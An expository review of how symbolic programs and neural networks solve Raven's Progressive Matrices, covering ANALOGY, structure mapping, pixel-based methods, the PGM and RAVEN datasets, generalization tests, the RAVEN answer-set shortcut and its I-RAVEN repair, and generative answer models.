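*Element salience as a predictor of item difficulty for Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Meo, Roberts and Marucci, 2007) compared problems that had the same rules but different drawings. People did worst on the original problems, which had many overlapping or unfamiliar elements. They did better when the elements either no longer overlapped or were easy to identify, and best when both were true. Because the rules can't explain the difference, this is evidence that the drawings affect how hard a problem is.

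Two further experiments in *A comparison between element salience versus context as item difficulty factors* compared abstract matrices whose elements were easy to pick out with matrices that showed realistic things in familiar settings. The coloured realistic matrices were the easiest. The black-and-white realistic matrices and the coloured abstract ones were equally difficult.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Carpenter and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the number of rules and the load on working memory. An element that is hard to pick out may add to that load, but Meo and colleagues suggest that the skill of picking it out doesn't necessarily depend on working memory. If so, two people with equally good working memory could get different scores because one is better at seeing the parts.

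### ANALOGY: trying every pairing

The first program to deal with this problem solved a simpler type of puzzle. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, which answers questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" Most of the questions came from a test for American college freshmen.

In the worked example, figure A is a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above it. In figure B, the rectangle is to the left of the triangle and the dot is gone. Figure C is a different shape with a Z inside it and a dot above it. In the right answer, the Z is to the left of that shape and the dot is gone.

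ANALOGY first splits each figure into parts and finds relations between them, such as "inside" and "above". It checks whether turning, resizing or reflecting one part would produce another. It then lists every way these similarities allow the parts of A to be matched with the parts of B. Here there is only one, in which the rectangle and the triangle stay and the dot disappears.

Next, the program matches figure C with each of the five options. It rejects two because they don't keep and remove the same numbers of parts as the change from A to B. In the other three, the Z could correspond to either the rectangle or the triangle. The shapes don't settle this, so ANALOGY tries both, which gives six possible rules. For each one, it takes the rule that turns A into B and deletes whatever doesn't also hold for C and the option. It then picks the version with the most left. This version pairs the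 Z with the rectangle, because both start inside another shape and end up to the left of it.

ANALOGY tries every matching of parts that similarity doesn't rule out and keeps the one that gives the most detailed rule. This is practical for figures with two or three parts, but with more parts the number of matchings soon becomes enormous.

Evans typed in every figure by hand as a list of lines and arcs with their coordinates, and also supplied the list of relations and the ways one part could turn into another. The program divided the figures into parts, which was simple if the parts didn't touch. A later version could also separate an overlapping triangle and rectangle if another figure in the problem showed them apart. According to *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, by Tomai, Lovett and colleagues, the part of the program that analysed the drawings was so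 limited that half of the examples in Evans's fuller 1968 account started from descriptions he had written by hand.

Evans never gave ANALOGY a complete test. He estimated that it would solve between 15 and 20 of 30 questions, when the median student scored 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth. That is impressive for 1964, but it is a guess by the program's designer.

### Structure mapping: aligning relations

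ANALOGY matches single parts first and then checks which relations still hold. Structure mapping, a theory of analogy by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, starts with the relations. Comparing two descriptions means finding the largest connected system of relations they share, and two parts correspond if they have the same place in that system, even if they look different.

Tomai and colleagues tried this on 20 of Evans's problems. Their program compared A with B and C with each option, then compared those differences, with a penalty for any left unmatched. It chose the same answer as ANALOGY on 18 problems and solved one that ANALOGY had failed. On the last, it gave a different answer that Tomai and colleagues consider equally good.

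Lovett and Forbus extended the method to Raven's test. In one of their problems, the first row shows an arrow to the left of a circle, then inside it, then to the right of it, and the arrow turns 90 degrees each time. The third row uses a rectangle and a trapezoid. The program goes through these steps:

1. It describes each cell as a list of elements and relations, such as "the arrow is left of the circle". If several similar elements form a group, it starts with the group.
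2. It compares neighbouring cells in the first row and records what changes. Here one element moves from left to right past another while turning.
3. It does the same for the second row, then compares the two patterns and keeps what they have in common.
4. If the patterns don't fit each other, it describes the rows in a different way and tries again.
5. It matches the elements in the third row with those in an earlier row. The rectangle corresponds to the arrow because it has the same relation to the trapezoid as the arrow has to the circle. The missing cell should therefore have the rectangle on the right, turned another 90 degrees.
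6. If it can't work out the missing cell, it puts each option in the gap and picks the one that makes the third row most like the others.

The fourth step matters most on hard matrices. In this step, the program can list what a row contains instead of what changes, which it needs to do for a distribution of three values. It can also treat each element separately. In one problem, every row has a circle, a square and a diamond, along with a group of squares, a line and an ellipse, but the pairs that share a cell vary from row to row, so only lists that treat the elements separately fit both complete rows.

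The program can also change how it divides figures into elements. In another problem, the first cell seems to contain an ellipse with an X inside it, the second an hourglass, and the third a squared-off hourglass. Comparing these whole shapes reveals no pattern, so the program breaks them into edges. It finds the squared-off hourglass in all three cells and groups those edges together. That leaves two horizontal curves in the first cell, two vertical curves in the second and nothing in the third. The second row follows the same pattern.

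A 2010 version of this program solved 44 of the 48 Standard problems it attempted, according to Kunda, McGreggor and Goel's *A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2013). The 2017 version attempted all 60 and did about as well as the average American adult. The problems that were hard for the program were also hard for people, especially those that required a more abstract description of the row or a new division into parts. Lovett and Forbus take this as a sign that much of the difficulty lies in finding a good way to describe the figures. They criticise the 1990 programs for leaving this out, because a person had already chosen descriptions that might make the cells easy to compare.

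The same objection applies to their own program, though less strongly. For each problem, a person redrew every figure in PowerPoint, using one shape for each object, and marked where the cells were. The person preferred closed shapes and long straight lines, as human vision tends to. The program therefore started from a sensible division into parts, though it could revise that division later. Lovett and Forbus also supplied the vocabulary of relations and the ways of describing a row, but no names for shapes.

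### Comparing whole pictures

The two-shape matrix can also be solved without matching elements, by treating each cell as a single picture. Every row contains the same three pictures in a different order. The third row already has the triangle above the circle and the circle above the square, so the missing picture is the square above the triangle.

The psychologist Earl Hunt proposed a method of this type in 1974 but never wrote the program. Kunda and colleagues later wrote one that treats each cell as a grid of pixels. It moves, turns, reflects or resizes a whole picture, or combines two pictures by adding their pixels, keeping only the pixels they share, or subtracting one from the other. It looks for the operation that best turns some cells into others, applies it to the cells next to the gap, and picks the option most similar to the result. One simple measure of similarity is the number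 of dark pixels that two pictures share divided by the number that are dark in at least one of them.

This works well for a rule such as figure addition. If the first cell has a horizontal line and the second a vertical one, overlaying the pictures gives a plus sign, and the program doesn't have to identify the lines. It works badly when each element follows its own rule. Moving or turning a circle with one dot can't produce a square with two, and the answer to the outline-and-dots problem isn't a copy of any other cell.

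Some evidence suggests that people also solve part of the test in this way. Kunda and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to explain their reasoning aloud while taking the Advanced form did worse on the problems that people would normally solve by eye. This may be one reason the students who talked in the 1990 study made more mistakes than those who didn't. It also means that a theory based on what people say may overstate how often they pick out and match separate parts.

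The first version of the program solved between 33 and 38 of the 60 Standard problems, depending on its settings, about as many as children aged 9 to 11 solve. A later version, described in *Visual problem solving in autism, psychometrics, and AI*, solved 50. An extended version, described in *Not quite any way you slice it* (Yang, McGreggor and Kunda, 2020), solved 57.

This program is given less to start with than the others. *The Role of Symmetry in Geometric Intelligence* says it has no prior knowledge of shapes and doesn't need to detect objects. Nobody has to type in descriptions or redraw the figures as separate parts. But its designers chose the operations, the cells to compare and the way to combine the results, and these choices matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues changed only the way of combining the results, the score ranged from 13, not far above guessing, to 57. Whole-picture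 operations are therefore enough for nearly all of the Standard test when their results are combined the right way, which Yang and colleagues found by trying combinations on the test itself.

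## What happened when neural networks were trained on matrices?

The programs described so far used rules or picture operations chosen by their designers, but a neural network starts without any. It is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In training, the network receives the pixels of a matrix and its answer set and gives each option a probability. A procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the right option's probability. After enough problems, the network may also solve matrices that were not in the training data.

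Raven's test has far too few problems for training a neural network. The Standard form has 60 and the Advanced form 48, and a network with a million weights could memorise them. In their survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) note that so few problems might not be enough to train even simple pattern-recognition models.

Researchers therefore wrote programs that generate new matrices. Each matrix must have exactly one option that fits, and the set must vary enough that the problems don't repeat. The Sandia software of 2010 produced matrices about as hard as Raven's when they had one or two rules and usually harder when they had more. Wang and Su published another generator in 2015, and in a test with 24 people its problems were statistically indistinguishable from Raven's. Neither was used to build a training set on the scale of the two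 that came next.

### How the two large sets are made

Barrett, Hill and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the Procedurally Generated Matrices dataset in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018). Its generator represents each rule as a triple made of a relation, an object type and an attribute.

| Part of the triple | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Relation | progression, XOR, OR, AND, consistent union |
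| Object | shape, line |
| Attribute | size, type, colour, position, number |

Most of the relations are close to the rules Carpenter and colleagues listed. XOR is a distribution of two values, and consistent union is a distribution of three. OR works like figure addition, while AND keeps only what the first two cells share. Some triples make no sense, such as a progression in line type, and excluding them leaves 29.

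The generator makes a matrix in four steps:

1. It picks between one and four triples at random.
2. It picks values for the attributes in those triples so that they follow the relation.
3. It fills in the other attributes. They either stay the same throughout or vary at random, as long as they don't create another rule by accident.
4. It draws the cells as pictures of 80 by 80 pixels.

For example, the triples "progression, shape, number" and "consistent union, shape, type" could produce a first row with one circle, two squares and three triangles. This is much like the outline-and-dots problem, except that the solver counts the shapes themselves. Barrett and colleagues made eight versions of the set, each with 1.2 million training problems, 20,000 validation problems for checking progress during training, and 200,000 test problems.

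Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RAVEN*, argued that such a large set with so little variety could make a network that had merely fitted its training data look as if it could reason. Their own set, RAVEN, has 70,000 problems, of which 42,000 are for training. It uses a grammar. A grammar of English builds a sentence out of phrases and the phrases out of words, and this one builds a scene out of components, such as a left and a right half, and each component out of a layout with elements in it. The set has seven arrangements:

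- one element in the centre
- a two-by-two grid
- a three-by-three grid
- one element on the left and one on the right
- one above and one below
- one inside another
- a small grid inside a larger element

The generator works as follows:

1. It picks a rule for each attribute. The rule can be constant, progression, arithmetic (the third cell is the sum or difference of the first two) or distribution of three values.
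2. It removes the parts of the grammar that can't follow these rules. A single element in the centre, for example, can't increase in number.
3. It picks an arrangement and starting values from what remains, and applies the rules to make a row.
4. It makes two more rows with the same rules.
5. It copies the right answer and changes one attribute to make each distractor.

Elements can also rotate, and elements in a grid can differ from one another, without any rule.

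A RAVEN matrix has 6.29 rules on average, compared with 1.37 in Procedurally Generated Matrices. This makes RAVEN sound much harder than it is, because the count treats a constant attribute as a rule. *A Cognitively-Inspired Neural Architecture for Visual Abstract Reasoning* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of RAVEN's rules are constant, and constant rules made almost no difference to the students in 1990.

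Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple solver that received each cell as a list of attributes, along with the four rules. It solved every problem by counting how many rules each option satisfied. A network has to learn the attributes and the rules from only pixels and right answers.

### The Wild Relation Network

Barrett and colleagues first tried ordinary image networks, which did badly. They then designed the Wild Relation Network, which compares cells in pairs. They named it after Mary Wild, Raven's wife, who contributed to the development of the test. For each of the eight options, the network goes through these steps:

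1. A small image network turns each of the eight given cells into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, with a label for the cell's position. It does the same for the option.
2. The nine vectors form a set, as if the option were already in the gap.
3. A second network, *g*, takes two vectors at a time and produces a new vector that describes how they relate.
4. The network adds up the results for all the pairs.
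5. A third network, *f*, turns the sum into a single score.

For option *k*, the score is

*s*ₖ = *f* ( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) ),

where the sum runs over every pair of vectors *y* and *z* in the set. The eight scores then become probabilities,

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₈)),

and the network chooses the option with the highest.

The same *g* handles every pair and every option, so whatever it learns about comparing two cells applies everywhere in the matrix. But each vector represents a whole cell, and no separate step matches the dots in one cell with the dots in another. If the network finds these correspondences at all, it has to do so through its learned weights.

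This table shows how the networks did when the test problems were new but of the same kind as the training problems.

| Network | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network | 62.6% |
| ResNet-50, a deep image-recognition network, scoring one option at a time | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50, with all the options at once | 42.0% |
| LSTM, a network that takes in the cells one after another | 35.8% |
| Simple image network | 33.0% |
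| ResNet-50 given only the options and no matrix | 22.4% |
| Chance level | 12.5% |

The ResNet that, like the Wild Relation Network, scored one option at a time did much worse, so comparing pairs of panels probably accounts for much of the Wild Relation Network's advantage. The network that was shown only the answer options, without the matrix, scored above chance, so the options alone contained some information about the correct answer.

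Problems that are easy for people were not always easy for the Wild Relation Network. Progression was the easiest of the rules involving change for the students in 1990, but on problems with one rule, the network got 55% of progressions right and 65% of OR problems. The attribute mattered even more, with the network solving 80% of problems about the number of shapes but only 26% of those about their size. Because progressions can apply to size, difficulty detecting small differences may explain some of the errors on progressions. As with people, irrelevant variation made problems harder for the network, which got 78.3% right when the attributes not governed by a rule stayed the same.

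### What happened with new values and new rules

People who take Raven's test have to solve problems unlike any they have met. To test networks in a similar way, Barrett and colleagues set up eight "regimes", each with a different relationship between the training and test problems. In the *neutral* regime, the training and test problems come from the same mixture. The other seven are held-out tests, in which every test problem contains something that never appears in training.

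| Regime | What is new in the test problems |
|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing except the particular matrices |
| Interpolation | values of size and colour that lie between the training values |
| Extrapolation | values of size and colour from the upper half of the range, after training on the lower half |
| Held-out attribute pairs | two attributes that never had rules together in training |
| Held-out triple pairs | two triples that never occurred together |
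| Held-out triples | one of seven triples that never occurred at all |
| Held-out line-type | a rule about the type of line |
| Held-out shape-colour | a rule about the colour of shapes |

The regimes differ in difficulty, so their test scores are hard to compare. The fairest measure is the gap between a model's score on the validation problems, which resemble the training problems, and its score on the test problems.

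| Regime | Validation | Test | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 0.4 |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 14.6 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.5 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 22.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 44.4 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 45.1 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 46.6 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 52.1 |

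With interpolation, or with new combinations of familiar triples, the network kept a good part of its accuracy, which is evidence that it didn't just memorise each combination. In the other four regimes it scored close to chance. On line type and shape colour it scored the same as the network that received no matrix.

The extrapolation result is the most striking, because the rules are the same as in training. The network solved progressions among small shapes but failed on progressions among large ones. A network can therefore learn to solve the training problems without learning a form of the rule that works for other values. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have had trouble perceiving the large shapes, since it had never processed any that size. If so, the failure is weaker evidence about its reasoning, but the network would still fail after a change that people would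 hardly notice.

The shape-colour result may have another cause. In these experiments, attributes without a rule varied at random, so if shape colour never had a rule in training, the network would have learned to ignore it. A person might learn the same from a million problems, but nobody taking Raven's test has had such training. Barrett and colleagues argue that somebody who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes. They accept that people have limits too. For instance, it isn't obvious what XOR means for size.

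### Training a network to name the rule

Barrett and colleagues also trained the Wild Relation Network to report which relations, objects and attributes a matrix used, as well as choosing an option. The report was a string of twelve ones and zeros, one for each possible relation, object and attribute. Training then minimised

total error = error on the answer + β × error on the report,

with β set to 10. A β of zero gives the original training.

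In the neutral regime, accuracy rose by about 14 points, from 62.6% to 76.9%. The gain was just as large for held-out triple pairs (41.9% to 56.3%) and larger for held-out attribute pairs (27.2% to 51.7%). The network was far more accurate when its report was right (87.4%) than when the report was wrong (34.8%).

Training the network to name the rules barely helped with unfamiliar triples or attributes. Accuracy rose from 19.0% to 20.1% on held-out triples and from 12.5% to 13.0% on the held-out shape-colour attribute. Extrapolation accuracy fell slightly, from 17.2% to 15.5%, although accuracy on the matching validation problems rose from 69.3% to 93.6%. The training did make the network much better at the kinds of problems it had trained on and at recombining their parts.

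The method also failed on RAVEN, where Zhang and colleagues found that it made no difference to the Wild Relation Network and cut the accuracy of their own best network from 59.6% to 20.7%. One likely reason is that the string doesn't show which relation goes with which attribute. If a matrix has a progression in number and an OR in line type, the string marks only progression, OR, number and type. RAVEN matrices have several rules each, so their strings would be even more ambiguous. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report in their survey that a different code, which gives the network a more accurate training signal, removed the problem.

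### How networks passed the human average

The average human score that later papers cite comes from the RAVEN study. Its participants were college students from a psychology department's pool of volunteers. They first solved practice problems with a single changing rule in one arrangement, then attempted matrices with more complicated rules in all seven arrangements. The researchers used only problems that were easy to see, in case some students had poor eyesight.

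The students got 84.4% right. They did best with one element in the centre (95.5%) and worst with the three-by-three grid (79.5%). The scores for all seven arrangements are multiples of 1/44, to within rounding, which suggests that each is based on only about 44 answers. A single answer would then change a score by more than two percentage points, so small differences between arrangements mean little.

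The first networks trained on RAVEN scored far below this. The Wild Relation Network scored 14.7%, barely above chance, and an ordinary ResNet scored 53.4%. Adding a module that followed the structure of each picture raised the ResNet's score to 59.6%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the Wild Relation Network's poor score to the greater variety of RAVEN's pictures, but the network also had 42,000 training problems instead of 1.2 million. Another network based on it improved substantially on a version of RAVEN five times larger, so the amount of data was probably part of the problem.

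Later that year, Zhang, Jia and colleagues reported human-level performance on RAVEN with a network called CoPINet (*Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, 2019). The network works out what the eight completed matrices have in common and subtracts that from each one, leaving what is distinctive about each option. An option's score doesn't depend on the order of the options, or on which of the first two rows comes first. Zhang and colleagues had found that the Wild Relation Network did 28% worse without its position labels, and took this as a sign that it was partly memorising positions.

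CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a flaw in RAVEN's answer sets lets a network find the right option without looking at the matrix. On I-RAVEN, a corrected version with new wrong options, CoPINet scored only 46.1%.

The first network to do very well on the corrected set was the Scattering Compositional Learner (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, 2020). It is built from three kinds of small network, for objects, attributes and relationships. It splits a vector into groups, applies the same small network to each group, and joins the results. A part that detects progressions therefore has to work on colour, size and shape alike, which encourages it to learn progression in general instead of "the colour gets darker". Wu and colleagues found one unit whose output changed almost linearly with the element's size, although the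 network was trained without size labels.

One network scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN and 88.9% on the neutral regime of Procedurally Generated Matrices with only about 137,000 weights. A network more than 300 times as large scored 60.8% on I-RAVEN. Reusing its parts seems to have helped the smaller network more than extra size would have.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues reported 96.9% on the original RAVEN with a network called CPCNet. It alternates between processing the individual pictures and processing the relations between them, and training pushes the two towards the same answer. It also scores each option separately, so it can't exploit the flaw by comparing options. Its result is therefore the fairest to compare with that of the students, who had the same kind of distractors. The Scattering Compositional Learner scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN, whose distractors differ from the right answer in more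 ways. According to Yang and colleagues, that makes them easier to reject for a network that scores options one at a time.

They also found that some of the networks' apparent difficulty in reasoning about grids came from a shortage of examples. Rules about number and position appear only in the arrangements with grids, and RAVEN has roughly 15 times as many examples of the other rules. When Yang and colleagues trained CPCNet on a more balanced set of the same size, the gap between grids and other arrangements shrank from 7.1 points to 2.0.

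PoNG, the last network in the table below, comes from *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025). It processes single cells, rows and pairs of rows along parallel paths.

| Solver | Year | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | Procedurally Generated Matrices, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network | 2018 | 14.7% | 23.8% | 62.6% |
| CoPINet | 2019 | 91.4% | 46.1% | 56.4% |
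| Scattering Compositional Learner | 2020 | 91.6% | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| CPCNet | 2023 | 96.9% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| PoNG | 2025 | – | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| College students | 2019 | 84.4% | – | – |

These figures depend on how each team trained its network. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk retrained 13 earlier networks with the same procedure, CPCNet got 70.4% on I-RAVEN instead of 98.5%. A gap of a few points between two networks is therefore not good evidence that one design is better.

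By 2020, networks trained from pixels had outscored the students on familiar kinds of problem. But the students had done only a short warm-up, while the networks had trained on 42,000 problems. Network scores also drop quickly when the training set shrinks. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues refused to publish a human average for Procedurally Generated Matrices, which they said would be misleading. In their informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score over 80%, while people who came unprepared often couldn't answer all the problems.

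The comparison with students is unfair to the networks in one way, because students already have years of experience of seeing, counting and comparing things, while a network has to learn all of this from the matrices. This could explain why a network needs so many examples, but not why it fails on larger shapes after training on a million smaller ones.

### Why high scores didn't carry over

Few researchers used Procedurally Generated Matrices to test generalization, its original purpose. Of the 32 methods in the 2022 survey, only nine had results for all eight regimes, and 15 had results for the neutral regime alone. A network can do well on the neutral regime and still generalize poorly. One from 2020 scored 98.0% on the neutral regime but 14.9% on extrapolation, which was lower than the Wild Relation Network's extrapolation score two years earlier.

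The 2025 study gives results in every regime for PoNG and six other networks published since 2020. The table compares the best of the seven in each regime with the Wild Relation Network.

| Regime | Wild Relation Network, 2018 | Best of seven later networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 99.1% |
| Interpolation | 64.4% | 91.6% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 93.7% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 97.7% |
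| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5% | 16.9% |

No single network achieved all of these scores. Networks had gone from struggling with new combinations of familiar rules to nearly solving them. Scores for rules on an unfamiliar attribute had hardly changed, and six of the seven networks scored between 12.6% and 14.3% on shape-colour, about the same as guessing. The best extrapolation score came from a network that first separates each cell into objects, and the other six scored between 19% and 29%.

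Małkiński and Mańdziuk found a milder version of the same problem in RAVEN-style matrices. In their set A-I-RAVEN, an attribute stays constant in every training problem and follows a different rule in the test. PoNG, which had scored 95.9% on ordinary problems, scored 80.3% when the attribute was colour, 73.5% when it was size and 59.4% when it was the type of shape. When two attributes changed rules this way, it scored between 32% and 45%.

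Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, went further and removed whole rules from the training data. One version of I-RAVEN left out every problem with a progression, and another left out every problem with a progression or arithmetic. Li trained three networks on each version and tested them separately on the remaining and missing rules. CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, a similar design, worked from pictures. The third was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but Li trained it from scratch on matrices written as lists of numbers, where a 3 in the place for shape meant a pentagon.

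| Network | One rule missing: familiar rules | One rule missing: missing rule | Two rules missing: familiar rules | Two rules missing: missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

Accuracy fell by 20 to 46 points with one rule missing and by 53 to 62 points with two. The transformer's results are the most informative because it received the attributes as numbers, so difficulty in recognizing the shapes can't explain why it failed.

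It also got most of each answer right. With a single element in the centre and no progressions in training, it predicted 96.9% of the individual numbers correctly but chose the right option only 45.3% of the time. The distractors often differ from the answer in only one or two numbers, so one mistake can lead it to the wrong option.

Li concludes that the networks rely on memorised patterns more than on reasoning. The results show that they had learned particular rules and not a general way of finding new ones. But most of the scores on rules missing from training are well above chance (12.5%), so some of what the networks learned carried over, and Li didn't test people under the same conditions. People rarely have to invent a rule for Raven's test either, as Carpenter and colleagues argued.

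## How could a network find the answer without seeing the matrix?

Several of the networks that beat the college students on RAVEN may have gotten their scores from the answer sets instead of the matrices. RAVEN's generator makes each distractor by copying the right answer and changing one attribute, which makes the right answer the most typical option. Zhang and colleagues chose this method partly to save computation and partly because they expected the small differences between options to make the problems harder.

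Suppose the right answer is a medium-sized, grey pentagon. Three of the seven distractors differ from it only in shape, two only in size and two only in shade.

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | pentagon | medium | grey |
| Distractor 1 | triangle | medium | grey |
| Distractor 2 | square | medium | grey |
| Distractor 3 | circle | medium | grey |
| Distractor 4 | pentagon | small | grey |
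| Distractor 5 | pentagon | large | grey |
| Distractor 6 | pentagon | medium | white |
| Distractor 7 | pentagon | medium | black |

Five of the eight options are pentagons, six are medium-sized and six are grey. Someone who picks the most common shape, size and shade gets the medium-sized grey pentagon without looking at the matrix.

This works for almost any mix of distractors. The right answer differs from each distractor in one attribute, which makes seven differences in total. Now take a distractor, and let *d* be the number of distractors that change the same attribute as it does. It differs in one attribute from the right answer and from the other *d* − 1 in its group, and in two attributes from the remaining 7 − *d*. Its total is

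1 + (*d* − 1) + 2(7 − *d*) = 14 − *d*,

which is 11 for the triangle and 12 for the small pentagon. The right answer always has the lowest total unless all seven distractors change the same attribute.

Raven's tests mix several kinds of wrong option, which should weaken the cue but may not remove it. The invented answer set for the outline-and-dots problem has a similar mixture, and choosing the most common outline and the most common number of dots still narrowly gives the right answer. Three options have a square outline, while two have a circle and two have a triangle. Three options have five dots, while two have four.

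### Networks that received only the options

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu, Ma and colleagues trained networks on RAVEN's eight answer options alone. They then did the same with I-RAVEN, their corrected set, which keeps RAVEN's matrices but replaces the distractors. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the results in their survey.

| Network, given only the options | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
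|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| Chance level | 12.5% | 12.5% |

CoPINet scored 94.2% on RAVEN without the matrix, higher than the 84.4% the students scored with it. Training strengthened whatever led to the right option, so the network could learn to count attributes without being programmed to. In RAVEN, the most common attributes among the options are a much simpler clue than the rules. A version of Wu and colleagues' Scattering Compositional Learner that received only the options also scored 94.2% on RAVEN, but its score fell to 12.2% on I-RAVEN.

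### Two ways to repair the answer sets

I-RAVEN builds its options by repeated doubling:

1. It starts with the right answer, the medium grey pentagon.
2. It picks an attribute, such as shape, and adds a copy with a wrong value. There are now a pentagon and a triangle.
3. It picks a second attribute, such as size, and copies both options with a wrong size. Two of the four options are now medium and two are large.
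4. It does the same with a third attribute, such as shade, which gives four grey options and four black ones.

Every value now appears four times among the eight options, so a vote on any attribute is a tie. Each option also differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three. Every option therefore has 12 differences in total, so none is more typical than the rest.

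I-RAVEN is also easier than RAVEN for a solver that understands only part of the matrix. Someone who has found only the rules for shape and size is left with two options in I-RAVEN and has a 50% chance of guessing right, compared with three options and a 33% chance in the RAVEN example. A network that uses the matrix should therefore score at least as well on I-RAVEN as on RAVEN, and a large drop strongly suggests that it was relying on the answer options.

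Benny, Pekar and Wolf repaired RAVEN differently, in a version called RAVEN-FAIR. Their generator adds options one at a time, making each new one by copying any option already in the list, right or wrong, and changing one attribute, so the distractors no longer all cluster around the right answer. But the right answer is always first in the list, so the generator tends to copy it more often than the later options, which may leave a faint cue. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a ResNet given only the options scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN, and they recommend I-RAVEN for this reason. The cue is weak compared with RAVEN's, but a network better at comparing options might gain more from it.

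### Which results survived

A network can only take a vote if it receives the options together. This largely explains which scores fell on I-RAVEN.

| Network | How it receives the options | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | together | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| LEN, a network that compares groups of three cells | together | 72.9% | 41.4% |
| ResNet with the structure module from the RAVEN study | together | 59.6% | 40.4% |
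| Wild Relation Network | one at a time | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Scattering Compositional Learner | one at a time | 91.6% | 95.0% |

CoPINet no longer scored at human level. The ResNet still beat the Wild Relation Network, but its lead shrank from about 45 points to 17. The Scattering Compositional Learner's score held up, as did that of CPCNet, which also scores options separately.

The survey lists six other networks that scored between 86.3% and 94.1% on RAVEN, higher than the students did, but had no result on I-RAVEN. Some of them may reason well, but their RAVEN scores can't show it, because a network that wasn't given the matrix scored 94.2%.

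### Making the machine draw the answer

A stricter remedy is to make the machine produce the missing figure before it receives any answer options. It is then hard to judge whether the figure is right.

The network in *IQ of Neural Networks* (2017) drew the next picture in a simple sequence, such as a triangle that turns by the same angle each time. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) reports that the average squared difference between the pixels of the network's drawings and those of the true pictures was about 0.0004. This measure is fair when only one picture is right, but in many matrices, attributes without a rule can take any value, so a correct drawing may look very different from the stored answer.

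*Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test* (2019) used a network that had learned to fill holes in photographs. With no training on matrices, it solved 27 of the 36 problems in Raven's Coloured form, where random guessing would solve about six. Many of those problems require only continuing a pattern.

*Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* (Pekar, Benny and Wolf, 2020) described the first network to generate answers to full matrices of the modern kind. One part of the network learns to compress a picture of a cell into a list of numbers and redraw it from the list. Another part compares the complete rows and columns and works out a list for the missing cell, which the first part then draws. The network adds randomness so that attributes without a rule can vary. It uses the wrong options in training, but it doesn't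 receive any options when it draws an answer.

Pekar and colleagues scored each drawing by placing it among the seven distractors and having a different network, already trained to solve matrices, choose an answer. On RAVEN-FAIR, that network chose the drawing 60.7% of the time. It chose the true answer 86.8% of the time, but only 69.5% when the drawing network had redrawn it. Much of the gap between 60.7% and 86.8% therefore came from poor drawing rather than poor reasoning.

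They also asked people to judge drawings for Procedurally Generated Matrices. On 30 problems of each kind, three trained participants chose the redrawn true answer 72.2% of the time and the generated one 63.3%. In a larger study, 22 people checked only whether the attribute with the rule had the right value. They found the right value in 70.1% of the generated figures and 6.4% of randomly chosen options.

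RAISE, a system from Shi, Li and Xue (2024), in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*, needs no distractors even in training. It works in four steps:

1. It turns each cell into several separate lists of numbers, ideally one for each attribute.
2. For each list, it compares the rows and columns and picks a rule from a small set that it has learned from all the matrices.
3. It applies the rule to predict the list for the missing cell.
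4. It draws the figure from the predicted lists.

For scoring, RAISE picks the option whose lists are closest to its prediction. It got 90.0% on RAVEN and 92.1% on I-RAVEN. It was almost perfect on problems with one element in the centre, but got only 68.2% and 71.3% on two-by-two grids, where random variation between elements makes the answer harder to predict. Training also needed labels naming the type of rule for 5% of the problems in simple arrangements and all of those in the two plain grids.

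Picking the option closest to the network's drawing turns the task back into multiple choice, and a wrong drawing still counts as right if the correct option is closer to it than any distractor. Shi and colleagues found that the scoring method can matter more than the drawing. When they tested Pekar and colleagues' network on RAVEN, it scored 12.0% when they chose the option with the most similar pixels and 32.7% when they chose the one the network rated highest.

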